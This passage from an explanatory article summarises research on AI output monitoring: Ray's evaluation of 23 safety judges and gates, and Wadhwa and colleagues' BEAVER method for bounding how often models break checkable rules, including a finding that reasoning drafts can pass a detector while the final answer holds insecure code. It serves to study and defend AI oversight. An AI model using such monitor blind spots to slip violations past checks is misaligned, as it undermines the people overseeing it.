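$$1 - (1 - 0.10 \times 0.05)^{100} \approx 39\%.$$

Blocking also changes what the model does next. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate and receive identical scores from the judge. After a block, one stops safely, while the other proposes another violation. Error rates from ungated runs therefore can't predict how well a gate will work. This matters especially for masks because a masked model always continues with some other token, so the judge must assess text that the model might never have written on its own.

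Ray tested 23 current judges by having them score 132 short instructions, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were violations. The usual measure for such a test is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary task. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect judge an AUC of 1. The 23 judges had AUCs from 0.66 to 0.86.

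Ray then set each judge's threshold by conformal calibration, a method that uses labelled examples to guarantee a maximum average miss rate. With a target of 5%, all 23 judges had to block everything, mostly because the sample was small. Each calibration used half of the 35 violations, and with 18 examples the method can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/19, or about 5.3%, even for a judge that catches them all. At the more informative target of 10%, Gemma-2-9B, whose AUC was 0.81, missed only 1% of the violations but wrongly blocked 78% of the acceptable instructions.

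### Measuring compliance without enforcing it

Even when a developer can't enforce a content rule, BEAVER can calculate bounds on how often a model breaks it, as long as a program can check the rule. This method, by Wadhwa and colleagues, explores the most probable outputs first. It works faster with a prefix-closed rule, because once a prefix breaks the rule, every output that begins with that prefix breaks it too.

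Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a model that must write a command to list files. The rule forbids `rm` (delete), `chmod` (change permissions) and any mention of a password file. The model begins with `ls` with probability 0.60, `rm` with 0.12 and `chmod` with 0.05. If BEAVER checks only finished commands, it needs eight calls to the model to establish that the probability of compliance lies between 58% and 91%. Checking prefixes lets it discard `rm` and `chmod` immediately, which saves three calls and lowers the upper bound to 83%.

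They tested five open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on three rules:

- **Privacy:** the response contains none of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron emails, a public collection of a bankrupt company's messages.
- **Secure code:** a detector with 64 patterns finds no insecure line in C or C++ code.
- **Toxicity:** no prefix of the response scores 0.5 or more on a classifier called Detoxify.

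Each rule had 300 prompts, all of which included instructions that pressed the model to break it. A prompt counted as risky if BEAVER could prove that the model had a more than 10% chance of breaking the rule.

| Model | Privacy | Secure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 51% | 34% | 18% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48% | 39% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54% | 40% | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 52% | 32% | 31% |
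| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 52% | 93% |

The models hardly differ on privacy, but on toxicity they range from 18% to 94%, and the smallest model has the best result. The true shares may be higher, because BEAVER couldn't always narrow the bounds enough to classify a prompt.

The bounds are mathematically certain, but for toxicity they describe how Detoxify classifies every prefix, so a response that quotes an insult to condemn it can fail at the quotation.

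Random sampling can be much weaker than BEAVER when the aim is a proof. In a separate comparison on six models, Wadhwa and colleagues gave a sampling method ten times as many model calls as BEAVER. Sampling proved an average of 9% of the secure-code prompts risky, compared with 25% for BEAVER, because it kept drawing the same probable responses. On the privacy task, where responses had at most 16 tokens, both methods proved about 55% of the prompts risky.

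BEAVER needs one model call for each unfinished text that the model reaches with a probability above a chosen tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method which extends one text per call can reach that tolerance with fewer calls. BEAVER therefore suits short or predictable responses (the other two tasks had a limit of 32 tokens) much better than long essays. It also needs the model's full token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and each calculation covers only one prompt.

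Wadhwa and colleagues also examined whether a reasoning model's draft reveals the risk in its answer. They sampled 500 chains of reasoning from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on secure-code prompts. The draft code passed the detector in 164 of them, but BEAVER proved that the answer that followed was risky in 80 of those 164. In the cases they inspected, the draft had passed because it stopped just before the insecure line, which the model then wrote in its answer.
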